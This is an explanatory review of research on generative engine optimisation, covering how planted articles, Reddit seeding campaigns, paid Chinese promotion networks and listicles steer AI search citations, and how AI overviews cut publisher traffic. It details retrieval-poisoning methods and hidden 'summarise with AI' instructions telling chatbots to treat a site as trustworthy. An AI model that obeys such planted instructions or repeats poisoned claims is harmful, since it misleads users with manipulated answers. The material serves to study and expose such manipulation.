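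GEO consultants often recommend adding FAQ blocks, summary boxes, author details and structured data (machine-readable labels for each part of a page). Across all websites, pages with these features get more citations. In the home internet market, pages with an FAQ block got 18% more, and pages with a summary box got 21% more. But websites that engines cite often for other reasons also use these features more. FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and on 23% in the least-cited quarter.

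Chen and Koudas therefore compared each page only with other pages on the same website. The 18% gain from an FAQ block became a 3% loss, and a 7.5% gain from structured data became a 5% loss. Neither loss was statistically significant, nor were the associations with summary boxes, author details or page speed. The same pattern appeared in the software market.

Pages whose titles were one standard deviation closer in meaning to one of the collected questions got 14% more citations than other pages on the same website. Pages whose best-matching paragraph was closer by the same measure got 15.5% more. Both results passed all five of the study's statistical checks in both markets. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a Cornell researcher said that text closely resembling the question can also have an especially strong influence on a language model, though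 the researcher's team did not post on the live Reddit site. The hobbyist made this kind of edit by changing the title to the question that the battery test answers.

Even so, a page's features explain little about how often engines cite it. Together they explained 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations among pages on the same website. How often ChatGPT's search returned a page, and how often it placed the page in its top five, explained 32%. Content still matters, because a close match helps the search find a page, but publishers can't see most of what determines the ranking. The ranking also changes. ChatGPT's citation counts from one fortnight shared 40% of their variation with the next fortnight's and 14% with those ten weeks later.

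These associations may not be causal, because a website's staff may write better titles for pages that they also improve in other ways. The consumer products may also behave differently from the small models that Chen and Koudas queried. But comparing pages within the same website does remove the most obvious reason why FAQ blocks and similar features seem to work.

Editing a page can't change everything that influences an answer. In a separate experiment, Chen and Koudas gave the models descriptions of competing products and changed only the brand names. Even when they told ChatGPT's model that the names were random, it put the same product in its top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. A company could improve its page and still rank badly if the model associates its name with a poor reputation.

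### An invented protocol

A model with little built-in knowledge of a subject depends more on what it retrieves. In the software market, where ChatGPT's model had built-in knowledge of few of the vendors, a cited third-party page that named a vendor made the odds of the answer naming that vendor about 40 times as high. In home internet, such a page made the odds about four times as high.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested the extreme case, a subject that does not exist. In April 2026 they published articles claiming that the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which they had invented, reduced cavitation in fuel tanks by 94.7%. The articles attributed this figure to an institute that they had also invented. They put one article on each of nine public sites, chosen because AI engines often cite them, including Medium, YouTube and several Chinese sites.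 They did the same for an invented ergonomic keyboard and for a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. They then asked ten live engines questions about each topic every day for a week.

Eight of the ten engines cited the protocol, including all four that mainly serve the English-language web: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity. Only three engines cited the articles about programmers, and three cited those about the keyboard. Of the four English-language engines, only Perplexity cited the articles about programmers, and none cited those about the keyboard. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that these two topics mostly failed to take hold.

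In a further experiment that complicates this summary, Liu and colleagues invented ten more subjects, including a snack shop, a toy and a television show, and posted about each on three sites. Within a week, nine of the ten had been picked up by at least one engine, and 32% of answers cited one of the posts. The exception was a storage box whose name the engines seem to have misread. Invented subjects therefore get into AI answers quite often, but seldom into the answers of every engine.

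An answer can also cite a page without repeating its claims. To trace their claims, Liu and colleagues put distinctive invented names and numbers in their articles. From the time an engine first cited the protocol, 63% of answers cited an article about it, but only 32% repeated one of the invented details. Grok repeated them in 53% of its answers and Perplexity in none. For the keyboard, 36% of answers cited an article and 5% repeated a detail.

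Liu and colleagues do not claim to know exactly why the protocol did best, because the novelty of the topic, the amount of competition and the type of question all varied together. But answers to questions with few existing sources are probably easier to influence. A search for a new name matches few other pages, so there is also less competition for citations. On home internet, ChatGPT cited only about 12% of the pages it consulted, whereas an engine that finds three relevant pages could cite them all. Finally, when the model writes the answer, it has no other page or memory that contradicts the claim.

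The debate about programmers had none of these advantages, since many people had already written about it. The keyboard was an intermediate case. Its name was new, but the researchers asked for comparisons and buying advice, which probably brought in pages about real keyboards.

In January 2026, the search consultant Lily Ray exploited the same lack of competition by publishing an article about a Google update that never happened. She writes in Search Engine Journal that Google's AI Overviews repeated the story within 24 hours, including its detail about leftover pizza. Hers was the only site making the claim, according to PPC Land's *The AI slop loop*.

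An official denial may not be enough to correct such a story. The SEO software company Ahrefs invented a maker of luxury paperweights, published an official FAQ for it and planted conflicting stories elsewhere. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs' fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* reports that almost all of the eight engines Ahrefs tested used planted claims that the FAQ denied. The journalist Roger Montti disputed Ahrefs' interpretation. The test is also hard to interpret because a fictional company has no true history that an engine could check.

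The choice of site also affects whether and when engines cite an article. Liu and colleagues wrote matched pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations, and published one of each pair on a site that engines often cite and the other on a site they rarely or never cite. In every pair, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. In the weakest case, 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress blog received no citations within a week. Deleting a page takes longer to affect answers than publishing one. After the researchers deleted all their articles about the protocol, ByteDance's assistant Doubao kept citing them for at least four days.

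### What each study holds fixed

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears if a page's expected share of an answer is split into three factors:

$$\text{expected share}=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{cited}\mid\text{retrieved})\times \text{share when cited}$$

Suppose an engine retrieves a page for 10% of the answers to a question, cites it in 12% of those, and gives it 20% of the text when it cites it. The page's expected share of an answer's text is then 0.24%. A rewrite that only doubled its share of the text when cited would raise this to 0.48%, while retrieving the unedited page every time would raise it to 2.4%. The tests of GEO and AutoGEO fix the retrieval rate at 100%, so rewriting can produce large gains in them even though page features explain little of the variation in live citations.

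The website makes a similar difference. Chen and Koudas found that only 13% of the variation in citations was between websites, but they analyzed only pages with at least two citations. A blog that engines never cite would not appear in their data, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with the failure of the WordPress blog. Their finding that FAQ blocks don't help within a website is also weak evidence about what a publisher could gain by posting on a different one.

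AutoGEO's tests changed one page and left the four competing pages the same, so its gains are best read as what the first publisher to use it might get. Puerto and colleagues found that such an advantage shrinks as others copy it. However, they tested weaker edits and measured position, so AutoGEO's gains might shrink at a different rate.

None of these studies edited existing live pages at random and then tracked whether answer engines retrieved them, cited them and changed their wording in response, so it is unclear how much of AutoGEO's gain would hold outside the laboratory. The evidence is stronger for subjects with few sources, since Liu and colleagues tested whole live engines. Their topics were invented, but many real questions also have few sources, such as those about a new product, a small local business or a private individual. A single misleading page could probably do the most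 harm on such questions.

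## Are pages now being written for AI answers?

Companies pay people to write pages and posts for answer engines. Two cases from 2026 show how the trade works, and researchers have since documented part of it. Any effect of the engines on the web as a whole is harder to establish, because many of these pages would also help a company in ordinary search and language models have made every kind of page cheaper to write.

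### Peptides on Reddit

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Regulators have approved some, such as insulin, but sellers also promote others tested only in animals. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators said sellers were spamming the community to get their products into chatbot answers. The moderators called this AEO, or AI-engine optimisation, another name for GEO.

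PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) includes a moderator's description of the method. Someone posts a vague question that every member has an opinion on, such as "Is all the hype around Vitamin D actually worth it?" The replies make the thread popular, and the moderator believed that engines favour popular threads. Other accounts then mention a brand at carefully chosen points. Some campaigns pay real people to post, while others "warm up" an account by posting on unrelated subjects until it looks like an ordinary member's.

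The moderators blamed companies that sell peptides and hormones, and the agencies that work for them. PPC Land doesn't name any peptide seller that paid for posts, or give any prices. It mentions RedRover, a firm that advertises "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts", but doesn't connect it to the peptide posts. It also doesn't report how the sellers measured success, or whether any answer from ChatGPT or Google changed.

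The evidence is therefore the judgement of people who read the community every day and distinguished planted posts from real ones by what one of them called pattern recognition. They may well be right about the motive, but they also described a surge of genuine interest in peptides and many AI-written posts, either of which would have made the community busier and worse. Reddit threads also rank well on Google, so one planted post can influence both AI answers and search results. An earlier report, 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google*, described companies using AI and bought accounts to reach the top of Google through Reddit, a practice that marketers call parasite SEO.

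### The bracelet that didn't exist

In 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, covered GEO in its annual 15 March evening programme on companies that cheat consumers. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) describes the main demonstration. An industry insider bought a program called Liqing GEO on a shopping site and entered details of a made-up smart bracelet, the Apollo-9. The program wrote more than a dozen promotional articles and posted two of them through ready-made accounts. Two hours later, he asked an AI model about the Apollo-9, and it repeated the articles' claims.

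Over the next three days he published 11 more articles, including invented expert reviews, industry rankings and customer testimonials. He then asked several models to recommend a smart health bracelet, without naming one, and two listed the Apollo-9. This test was harder than the first because pages about real bracelets were competing for the same answer. It is unclear how many models he asked, or how often.

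China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) points out that the insider staged the Apollo-9 demonstration for CCTV's reporters, so it shows that the method can work but not how many companies use it. The rest of the programme is better evidence of a market. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could put a client in the top three on any AI platform. China Media Project also cites the news site Sixth Tone, which found three-month subscriptions on sale for 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (roughly $520 to $4,765).

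Three months later, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reported that the trade had never stopped and that the broadcast had made it better known. Sellers had changed their vocabulary, and instead of offering to influence a model's answers, they now offered "source management" or a more "accurate" understanding of the brand. The keenest buyers were small or new brands that could not afford to advertise on the big platforms, especially makers of health products, cosmetics and specialised appliances.

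An employee of one provider told the newspaper that some of the articles appear in paid slots on local and industry news sites, which the sellers believe influence the models more. Others, the employee said, go to self-publishing accounts on large portals, which cost less and accept material that news sites reject. An obscure liquor brand used small websites to announce that it had scored higher than Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous spirits, and several AI platforms then included it in their top ten.

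Sellers measure success by asking the AI about the product before and after the campaign. If the brand was missing the first time and appears the second time with the intended description, the trade calls this basic delivery. Clients may also want the description to be positive and the brand to appear however the user words the question. This test favours the seller because answers vary from run to run, and a seller who keeps asking will probably get a good one eventually to show the client.

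### Mapping one network

To investigate the Chinese GEO trade for *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then looked up the other brands these accounts promoted, searched for those brands on three publishing platforms, and repeated the process with each new account. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared titles with another account, or was one of several accounts that posted about the same client within a day.

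This led them to 3,755 accounts. They collected the articles from 1,985 of them and classified about 466,000 articles as paid promotion. They had paid for two of these articles themselves, and they used titles and posting patterns to infer that the rest were paid for. A human checker agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample of 153 articles. The rule for accounts was less selective. In another sample, it accepted five of the seven accounts that the checker considered ordinary.

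The network's median account on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, had nine followers, so its articles had to reach people through a search engine or an AI assistant. Ranked recommendation lists grew from 16% of the network's promotional articles on the site in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search.

Most of this change came from new accounts. Accounts that started in 2025 published half of that year's promotions, and 79% of those were listicles. Among accounts active in both years, the median share rose only from 7% to 10%. Strategic classification usually assumes a fixed group of people, but here the group changed. An engine that looks for changes to existing pages could miss most of the shift.

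Tang and colleagues then asked nine engines, including ChatGPT and Gemini, the buying questions that the network's articles target. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the pages the engines cited. The share is 20% if every page that names the client is counted, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. Neither figure applies to AI answers in general, because the questions were about the network's own subjects.

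In a second set of questions, the engines named the client in 52% of answers and a leading rival in 68%. Clients with more articles were not named more often. These results cast doubt on the promise of a top-three place, and clients who pay by the article may be wasting money. The vendors' advertising for themselves seems to work better. When the researchers asked the engines which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network promotes.

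### Counting pages elsewhere

Well-known Western companies publish similar lists under their own names. Il Post's *Influenzare le risposte dei chatbot può essere semplice* (2026) cites counts from The Atlantic. Shopify had published at least 60 lists of the best e-commerce platforms, always with Shopify first. Figma, which makes design software, had at least six lists with itself at the top, and the project management company ClickUp had almost 300.

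Companies have an incentive to publish listicles because AI answers often cite them. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) reports that listicles receive 35.7% of AI citations to articles, guides, videos and similar content. Ahrefs, which has a commercial interest in the subject, reports that they make up 44% of cited pages of all kinds. But these are counts from a single period, and companies wrote such lists long before answer engines existed. Half of the listicle titles in the Chinese network already promised a ranking in 2021.

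Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, looked for a trend across many websites. They trained a detector on pages before and after GEO rewriting, and on pages that a language model had only polished, so that it would learn to ignore ordinary AI editing. They then ran it on 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries, and it flagged 8.9% of them. It flagged 11 of the 54 Amazon pages and none of the 613 Wikipedia pages. The share flagged was 7.0% among pages last modified in 2024, 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026.

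I would not read this as a doubling of GEO in two years. Only a fifth of the pages gave a usable modification date, and a page dated 2024 has not been updated since, so the comparison is partly between neglected pages and maintained ones. The test results also imply that the detector wrongly flags about 11% of AI-written pages that have had no GEO rewriting, compared with about 1% of human-written ones. If the web had gone from entirely human-written to entirely AI-written, these false alarms alone would have added about ten percentage points, slightly more than the whole rise. The real shift was smaller, so the spread of AI-written text probably explains part of the increase. According to *SlopShape* (2026), AI-written text is most common on commercial pages, which also have the most to gain from GEO.

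Page features such as FAQ blocks are no better as a sign of GEO. Chen and Koudas downloaded each page only once, so their data can't show whether anyone added a block because of AI. A few features are clearly aimed at AI, such as the "summarise with AI" buttons Il Post describes, which contain hidden instructions telling the user's chatbot to remember the site as a trustworthy source. Human visitors don't read these instructions, and the instructions don't improve the page's position on Google.

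### What would show that engines caused the change?

To show an effect of the kind that performative prediction describes, one needs a change in an engine at a known date, a measure of content before and after it, and a comparison group of pages that had nothing to gain. The estimate is then a difference between two differences:

$$\text{effect}=(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})-(B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}})$$

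Here $A$ is the share of pages that are, for example, listicles on sites that the engine can cite, and $B$ is the same share on sites that it can't. Suppose $A$ rises from 20% to 45% and $B$ from 20% to 35%. The engine's effect is 10 points, and the other 15 come from something that affected both groups, such as cheaper writing. This calculation works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the engine.

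*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) comes closest to this design. Zhao and Berman compared 30 newspaper websites with 100 large retail sites before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Relative to the retailers, the newspapers added 68% more interactive elements, such as buttons and forms, and 50% more advertising and tracking code. The study found no sign that they published more text. Zhao and Berman suggest that newspapers were moving towards material that a language model can't easily copy, though they may have added the advertising code because they needed money.

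The study's timing and comparison group are poorly suited to this question. ChatGPT could not search the web when it was released, and the main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews. The comparison group, retailers, also has plenty to gain from AI recommendations. The clearest reaction in the study was that, from mid-2023, about three-quarters of the top news publishers told AI companies not to crawl their sites. This is plainly a response to AI and has no use in ordinary SEO.

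| Evidence | Known change in an engine | Comparison group | Measured change in content | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit moderators, in PPC Land | None | None | No count | Google rankings, interest in peptides, AI writing |
| Tang and colleagues | Gradual arrival of web search | Non-promotional posts by the same accounts | Yes, over several years | Ordinary search, new clients |
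| Chu and colleagues | None | None | Only by date of last edit | AI writing, neglected pages |
| Zhao and Berman | ChatGPT's release | Large retailers | Yes | Falling income, changes in web design |

In the Chinese network, the share of listicle titles that included the year rose from 11% in 2021 to 51% in 2026, but the share in non-promotional posts never went much above 14%. A general fashion in titles therefore can't explain the rise, though a wish to rank in ordinary search could. The network also placed about 40,000 promotions on 360kuai, a news platform that none of the nine engines cited, which raises doubts about how closely it targets AI. Vendors may be after ordinary search traffic, or may post wherever it is cheap. However, the researchers could not test ByteDance's Doubao, which may use different sites.

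The network reacted after the March broadcast, which had used ranked lists as its example. Among 135 accounts with enough posts before and after it, the share of promotions with a ranking in the title fell from 54% to 40%. One bicycle brand kept its rankings until September 2026, then replaced nearly all of them within days. Many of the new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, before claiming to explain where the brand really stood. The switch coincided with a regulator's bulletin against GEO marketing. Such publishers can evidently change their pages quickly, but here they may have been reacting to publicity or the threat of punishment rather than to a change in the engines.

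Google's search results include both ordinary and adult Reddit communities, but its AI Overviews are not allowed to cite the adult ones. This rule allows a cleaner comparison, which Zhang and Cui (2026) made in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* by measuring comments and the number of people commenting in the two kinds of community. Posts in either can rank on Google, so ordinary search optimisation is unlikely to explain a gap that opens between them. Counting planted brand mentions in the same communities would more directly test what the r/biohackers moderators suspected.

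## Do AI answers weaken the reason to publish?

Many publishers depend on visits, so an answer engine can also change the web by changing who still finds it worthwhile to publish. Recent studies have measured how clicks, page views and comments changed after Google introduced AI Overviews. The results are mixed, partly because the studies measured different things.

### Clicks with and without the summary

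The best evidence on clicks is a randomised experiment on Google's live search engine, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,065 American desktop users in January 2026 and paid them to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. The extension removed every AI Overview for another 374 and moved the other results up. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

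About 42% of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people who saw the overview averaged 0.38 clicks per search from unpaid results to outside websites, and those whose extension hid it averaged 0.61. The overview cut these clicks by 38%, a figure Agarwal and Sen have since revised to 39.8%. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. The groups also made about the same number of searches, although Google has argued that overviews may lead people to search more.

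The loss is smaller when averaged over all searches, including those without an overview. The control group made 0.52 clicks per search, 19% fewer than the other group's 0.64. This loss would grow if Google showed overviews more often. Nearly all of the loss came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google placed more than 80% of them.

Citations in the overview did little to make up for this, since they produced only about 8% of all clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an observational study, found that users clicked a cited source on 1% of their visits to pages with an overview. Readers don't seem to have gained much from the overviews. In the experiment, people who never saw one were just as satisfied with Google and found information just as easily.

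Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, where people made only 0.36 clicks per search. Many in this group dropped out or found ways around the extension, so this figure is less reliable.

### Wikipedia's missing readers

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) studied a single large publisher, Wikipedia, over a longer period. They compared 52,262 English articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, whose readers mostly had no overviews yet because Google began testing them in the United States on 22 March 2024 and did not extend them to other countries until 15 August. They estimate that overviews reduced views of the English articles by about 15%, with the largest fall for articles on culture (20%) and the smallest for science and technology (7%).

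The 15% estimate depends heavily on whether one compares the declines in views or in percentages. Before the test, the average English article had 1,458 views a day and the average article in the other languages had about 153. The English articles then lost 242 views a day and the others about 21. The difference is about 221 views, or 15% of the English articles' earlier average. In percentages, however, the English articles lost 16.6% and the others 13.5%. If whatever reduced reading in the other languages reduced English reading in the same proportion, only a drop of about 3.5% can be attributed to the overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan get the same figure when they fit a model of proportional change, and 8.1% from another version that gives popular articles more weight.

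They prefer the 15% partly because advertising income depends on the number of views. That is a good reason to express the loss in views, but it doesn't show how many readers English Wikipedia would have lost anyway. Some other cause probably contributed, because *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found that views of selected German, Spanish and French articles also fell from 2024. But many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and had no overviews, which would make all three estimates too low.

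Wikipedia's traffic has continued to fall. Cyber Daily's *Wikipedia says AI is hurting traffic* (2025) reports that human traffic between March and August 2025 was 8% lower than a year earlier. The Wikimedia Foundation blamed both generative AI and social media for the drop.

### More comments on Reddit

Zhang and Cui found the opposite effect on Reddit. They followed 70,683 ordinary communities, which Google's overviews are allowed to cite, and 34,329 adult ones, which they are not, from January 2024 to July 2025. They date the effect from 15 August 2024, when overviews reached six more countries. Relative to the adult communities, the ordinary ones gained 12.6 comments a day, or 12.0%, and 6.7 commenters, or 12.4%. The two percentages are nearly equal, so the gain came from more people commenting rather than from regulars commenting more. Smaller communities gained proportionally more,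 with comments rising by 56% in the second-smallest quarter and by 10% in the largest.

Zhang and Cui also had Gemini sort the communities by whether a reader could get most of the value from the posts alone. Readers can do this in a community that posts sports scores, but not in one that gives relationship advice. Communities built on experience and discussion gained 17.6 comments a day, compared with 7.7 for those built on facts.

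This advantage shrank after Google launched AI Mode worldwide on 21 August 2025. AI Mode let people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page. The extra gain in comments for experience-based communities disappeared, and their extra gain in commenters fell by 59%. By November 2025, the whole effect on Reddit was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The timing is consistent with AI Mode being the cause, because the gains had held steady from April to July. But AI Mode launched everywhere at about the same time, so some other change that autumn is hard to rule out.

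New posts matter more to publishing than comments do, although engines can read both. Zhang and Cui examined how many new posts appeared and how many people wrote them, but say only in a footnote that the results were not "statistically revealing". They give no estimate, so it is unclear whether overviews had no effect on new posts or an effect that the data were too noisy to detect.

### Are adult communities a fair comparison?

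The comparison has several strengths. Both groups use the same website and recommendation system. About 98% of people who take part in adult communities never appear in ordinary ones, so users moving between the two are unlikely to explain the result. Zhang and Cui also checked three events from early 2024 that might have favoured ordinary communities, including Reddit's licensing deal with Google and a change to Google's ranking. Comments in the two groups did not diverge in the month after any of these events.

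However, the groups are quite different. Before August 2024, ordinary communities averaged 105 comments a day and adult ones averaged 32. Gemini put 74% of the adult communities in the facts category, mostly because people go there for pictures, compared with 48% of the ordinary ones. The groups' trends before August 2024 were also not exactly parallel. The result for comments would lose statistical significance if later departures from parallel trends were more than 30% as large as the biggest earlier one, which isn't a wide margin. About a quarter of the estimated gain in comments comes from a decline in the adult communities, which lost 3.4 comments a day while the ordinary ones gained 9.2.

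A more basic problem is that overviews affect adult communities too. When Zhang and Cui searched Google for the titles of 500 adult posts, 38% produced an overview, always citing other pages. An adult community can therefore lose readers to an overview but can't gain any from being cited in one. The 12% is best read as the advantage of being citable once overviews exist. We can't tell from it whether ordinary communities have more comments than they would if Google hadn't launched overviews.

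### Replacement and discovery

Zhang and Cui explain the contrast between Reddit and Wikipedia with two opposing effects. In the replacement effect, the summary gives readers what they wanted, so they don't visit the source. In the discovery effect, the summary shows readers a source they would not have found, so they visit it. Replacement should be stronger for facts, because a summary can state a fact completely. The hobbyist's finding that the cheapest earbuds ran for 5 hours 40 minutes fits in one sentence, unlike a long argument about which pair starts to hurt after an hour.

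The balance also depends on how many visitors a page already had. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people who ask a question used to open a popular page. If 20 of them now read only the summary and its citation brings in 5 others, the page loses a net 15 visits. A small forum that only 2 people used to find can lose at most 2, so gaining 5 new visitors leaves it better off. This may be why small and mid-sized Reddit communities gained proportionally more.

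The explanation is plausible but not well tested. Reddit's fact-based communities also gained comments, which Zhang and Cui attribute to Reddit being a forum. The contrast across websites compares only two, using a different measure for each. Because the Reddit result counts comments rather than visits, Reddit could have gained commenters while losing silent readers. The click experiment is consistent with the Reddit result, because it averages over all websites, and some may gain visits while the total falls.

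### From fewer visits to less writing

None of these studies shows that anyone stopped publishing. For sites that depend on advertising, though, the cost of lost visits is easy to estimate. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put a typical publisher's income at $8.50 to $24.28 per thousand page views. Suppose a review of earbuds would earn $85 to $243 a month at these rates, from 10,000 visits through searches that now show an overview. A 38% fall in those visits would cost the site $32 to $92 a month. A reviewer who has to buy six pairs and test them for a month might well decide not to write the review.

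Unpaid writers may also care about their audience. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2011 study of Chinese Wikipedia that found that audience size affects volunteers' incentive to contribute. The most direct evidence of a fall in writing comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Zhang and Cui cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. But ChatGPT did not link to its sources then, so there was no discovery effect to offset the loss. Zhang and Cui also cite a study that found no comparable decline on Reddit.

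### When creators can refuse to share

Publishers can also keep writing but refuse to let AI systems use their work. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, model both choices. The players are $n$ creators and a platform with its own AI. Creator $i$ chooses the quality $x_i$ of their work, at a cost $c_i(x_i)$ that rises more and more steeply, and the share $s_i$ of it, from 0 to 1, that the AI may use. The AI's quality is $Q=\alpha\sum_j x_js_j$, where $\alpha$ is how efficiently the AI uses the shared work. Total human quality $X=\sum_j x_j$ determines the number of users, $T$. Users divide their attention among the creators and the AI in proportion to quality.

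The platform moves first by promising a fraction $\rho$ of the AI's revenue to the creators who share, in proportion to what each contributes. Each creator then earns

$$U_i=T\,\frac{x_i}{X+Q}+\rho\,T\,\frac{Q}{X+Q}\cdot\frac{x_is_i}{\sum_j x_js_j}-c_i(x_i)$$

The terms are income from the creator's own audience, a share of the AI's revenue, and the cost of the work. Substituting the formula for $Q$ combines the first two into $T\,x_i(1+\alpha\rho s_i)/(X+Q)$. Sharing raises the numerator by earning a payment, but it also raises the denominator by strengthening a competitor. The payment outweighs the damage exactly when

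$$\rho>\tau_i=\frac{x_i}{X+\alpha\sum_{j\ne i}x_js_j}$$

This condition doesn't depend on $s_i$, so each creator shares either everything or nothing (unless $\rho$ equals $\tau_i$, when any amount is equally good). The largest contributors have the highest thresholds, so they are the most inclined to withhold.

If three creators have qualities 6, 3 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, their thresholds are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when nobody shares. At an offer of $\rho=0.4$, the two smaller creators share, and the AI gets 4 of the 10 units of quality. Their sharing strengthens the AI and lowers the largest creator's threshold to 0.5, which is still above the offer. At an offer of 0.55, the largest creator shares too, and all three earn 15% less, before costs, than if nobody had shared. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leaves everyone worse off.

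In the full model, creators also adjust their quality, and Keinan and Ben-Porat look for a pure Nash equilibrium in which everyone shares. They proved that each value of $\rho$ allows at most one such equilibrium. There is always one when $\rho$ is 1, but none when $\rho$ is 0, because sharing then only helps a competitor. For a common family of cost functions, even a small $\rho$ is enough for one to exist once there are many creators, because each has little influence on the AI. But a low payment also weakens the incentive to do good work. They proved that when creators are identical, total quality rises with $\rho$. Their main result is an efficient method for finding a payment that earns the platform nearly as much as any full-sharing equilibrium could. These results come from proofs and simulations, with no data from real creators.

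The open web differs from this model. Most small publishers get no payment, so $\rho$ is close to 0 for them, yet many still let engines read their pages. One reason is that a single blog among thousands of sources hardly weakens the AI by leaving. Agarwal and Sen also point out that Google can still show an overview built from other pages, so a publisher who opts out loses the citation and probably most of the clicks.

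Related models study how a writer or the AI should respond to this. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024), by Esmaeili and colleagues, models one person competing with an AI and examines when that person should write, rather than whether to share. In two papers by Taitler and Ben-Porat, the AI is the strategic player. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024) describes how an AI that draws people away from a forum can leave all users worse off. In *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (2025), the AI can decline to answer some questions fully so that people keep using the forum, whose posts it needs. *Strategic Content Creation* (2025), slides by Ben-Porat, shows that in the worst cases an AI that always answers could have earned any multiple of its actual revenue, and nearly halves users' welfare. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Overviews Benefit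 Search Engines?*, similarly argue that overviews may discourage good content and eventually reduce the search engine's profit.

### Who would be left?

Keinan and Ben-Porat's model has no manipulators, but a manipulator could benefit when other creators withhold their pages. Suppose the smallest of the three creators is a seller whose page only looks informative. If everyone shares, the seller provides 10% of what the AI reads. If the largest creator withholds, that share rises to 25% without the seller doing anything new. If the platform pays nothing, both honest creators withhold, but the seller still shares because it profits whenever the AI repeats its claims, so the AI reads only the seller's page.

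The real web is unlikely to reach that extreme, because many honest sources, such as government agencies and some hobbyists, publish without depending on visits. Some manipulators do depend on visits. A site that publishes invented reviews to sell advertising loses income to AI overviews just as a careful reviewer does. Manipulators become a larger share of publishers only if honest publishers leave faster than they do. That is most likely where the honest sources rely on advertising or commissions and the manipulators sell the product, as with earbuds or peptides.

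Even then, the effect would vary by subject. If 10 of 100 pages on a subject are manipulative and half of the honest ones disappear, the manipulative share rises from 10% to 18%. If a subject has only three pages and one is manipulative, losing one honest page raises the share from a third to a half. Competition among the remaining publishers, discussed later, could also change these figures.

The Reddit, Wikipedia and click studies can't show whether this is happening, because none of them separates honest publishers from manipulative ones. Agarwal and Sen only conjecture that answers might get worse if good publishers withhold their work. Zhao and Berman documented that most top news publishers refuse to let AI companies crawl their sites, which fits the prediction that large contributors withhold first. But those publishers may also have been blocking crawlers to obtain licence fees, and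 the study didn't measure which pages the engines used instead. The count by Tang and colleagues of cited pages from one promotional network covers only one point in time. A proper test would put the same questions to the engines every few months and record whether honest pages drop out of the results and, if so, whether they were deleted, blocked or outranked.

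## What happens when every publisher optimises?

The experiments described earlier changed one page at a time or gave a group of publishers a single round of edits. On the web, publishers and their rivals can repeatedly check what an engine cites and revise their pages. Evidence on the effects of this repeated competition comes mostly from simulations. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of 45 studies, assigns only moderate confidence to the claim that wide adoption erodes each adopter's gain, because few studies have examined competing publishers on the real web. The claim rests largely on Puerto and colleagues' finding that gains approach zero once all ten competitors make the same edit. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) treats this finding as a sign that optimisation is zero-sum.

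### Twenty rounds against a fixed ranker

*CHASE* simulates a population of pages that repeatedly adapts to a fixed ranker. It covers six domains (retail, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates), with 20 queries in each and 5 to 10 candidate pages per query.

In each round, a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, first ranks the pages for every query five times, with the pages in different orders, and the simulation averages the results. The simulation then measures 25 features of each page, such as its length, its number of paragraphs, how many statistics and quotations it contains, and how close it is in meaning to the query. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, estimates which features distinguish the top 10% of pages from the rest. The five features with the largest weights become targets, each set to its average among those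 top pages.

The winning pages stay as they are. In each round, a losing page has an average 29% chance of being rewritten by a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, which moves it towards the five targets and is instructed not to invent facts. For example, if the winners average eight paragraphs and a losing page has three, the model adds paragraph breaks. The next round starts from the changed pages. Over 20 rounds, a page that never wins is rewritten nearly six times on average.

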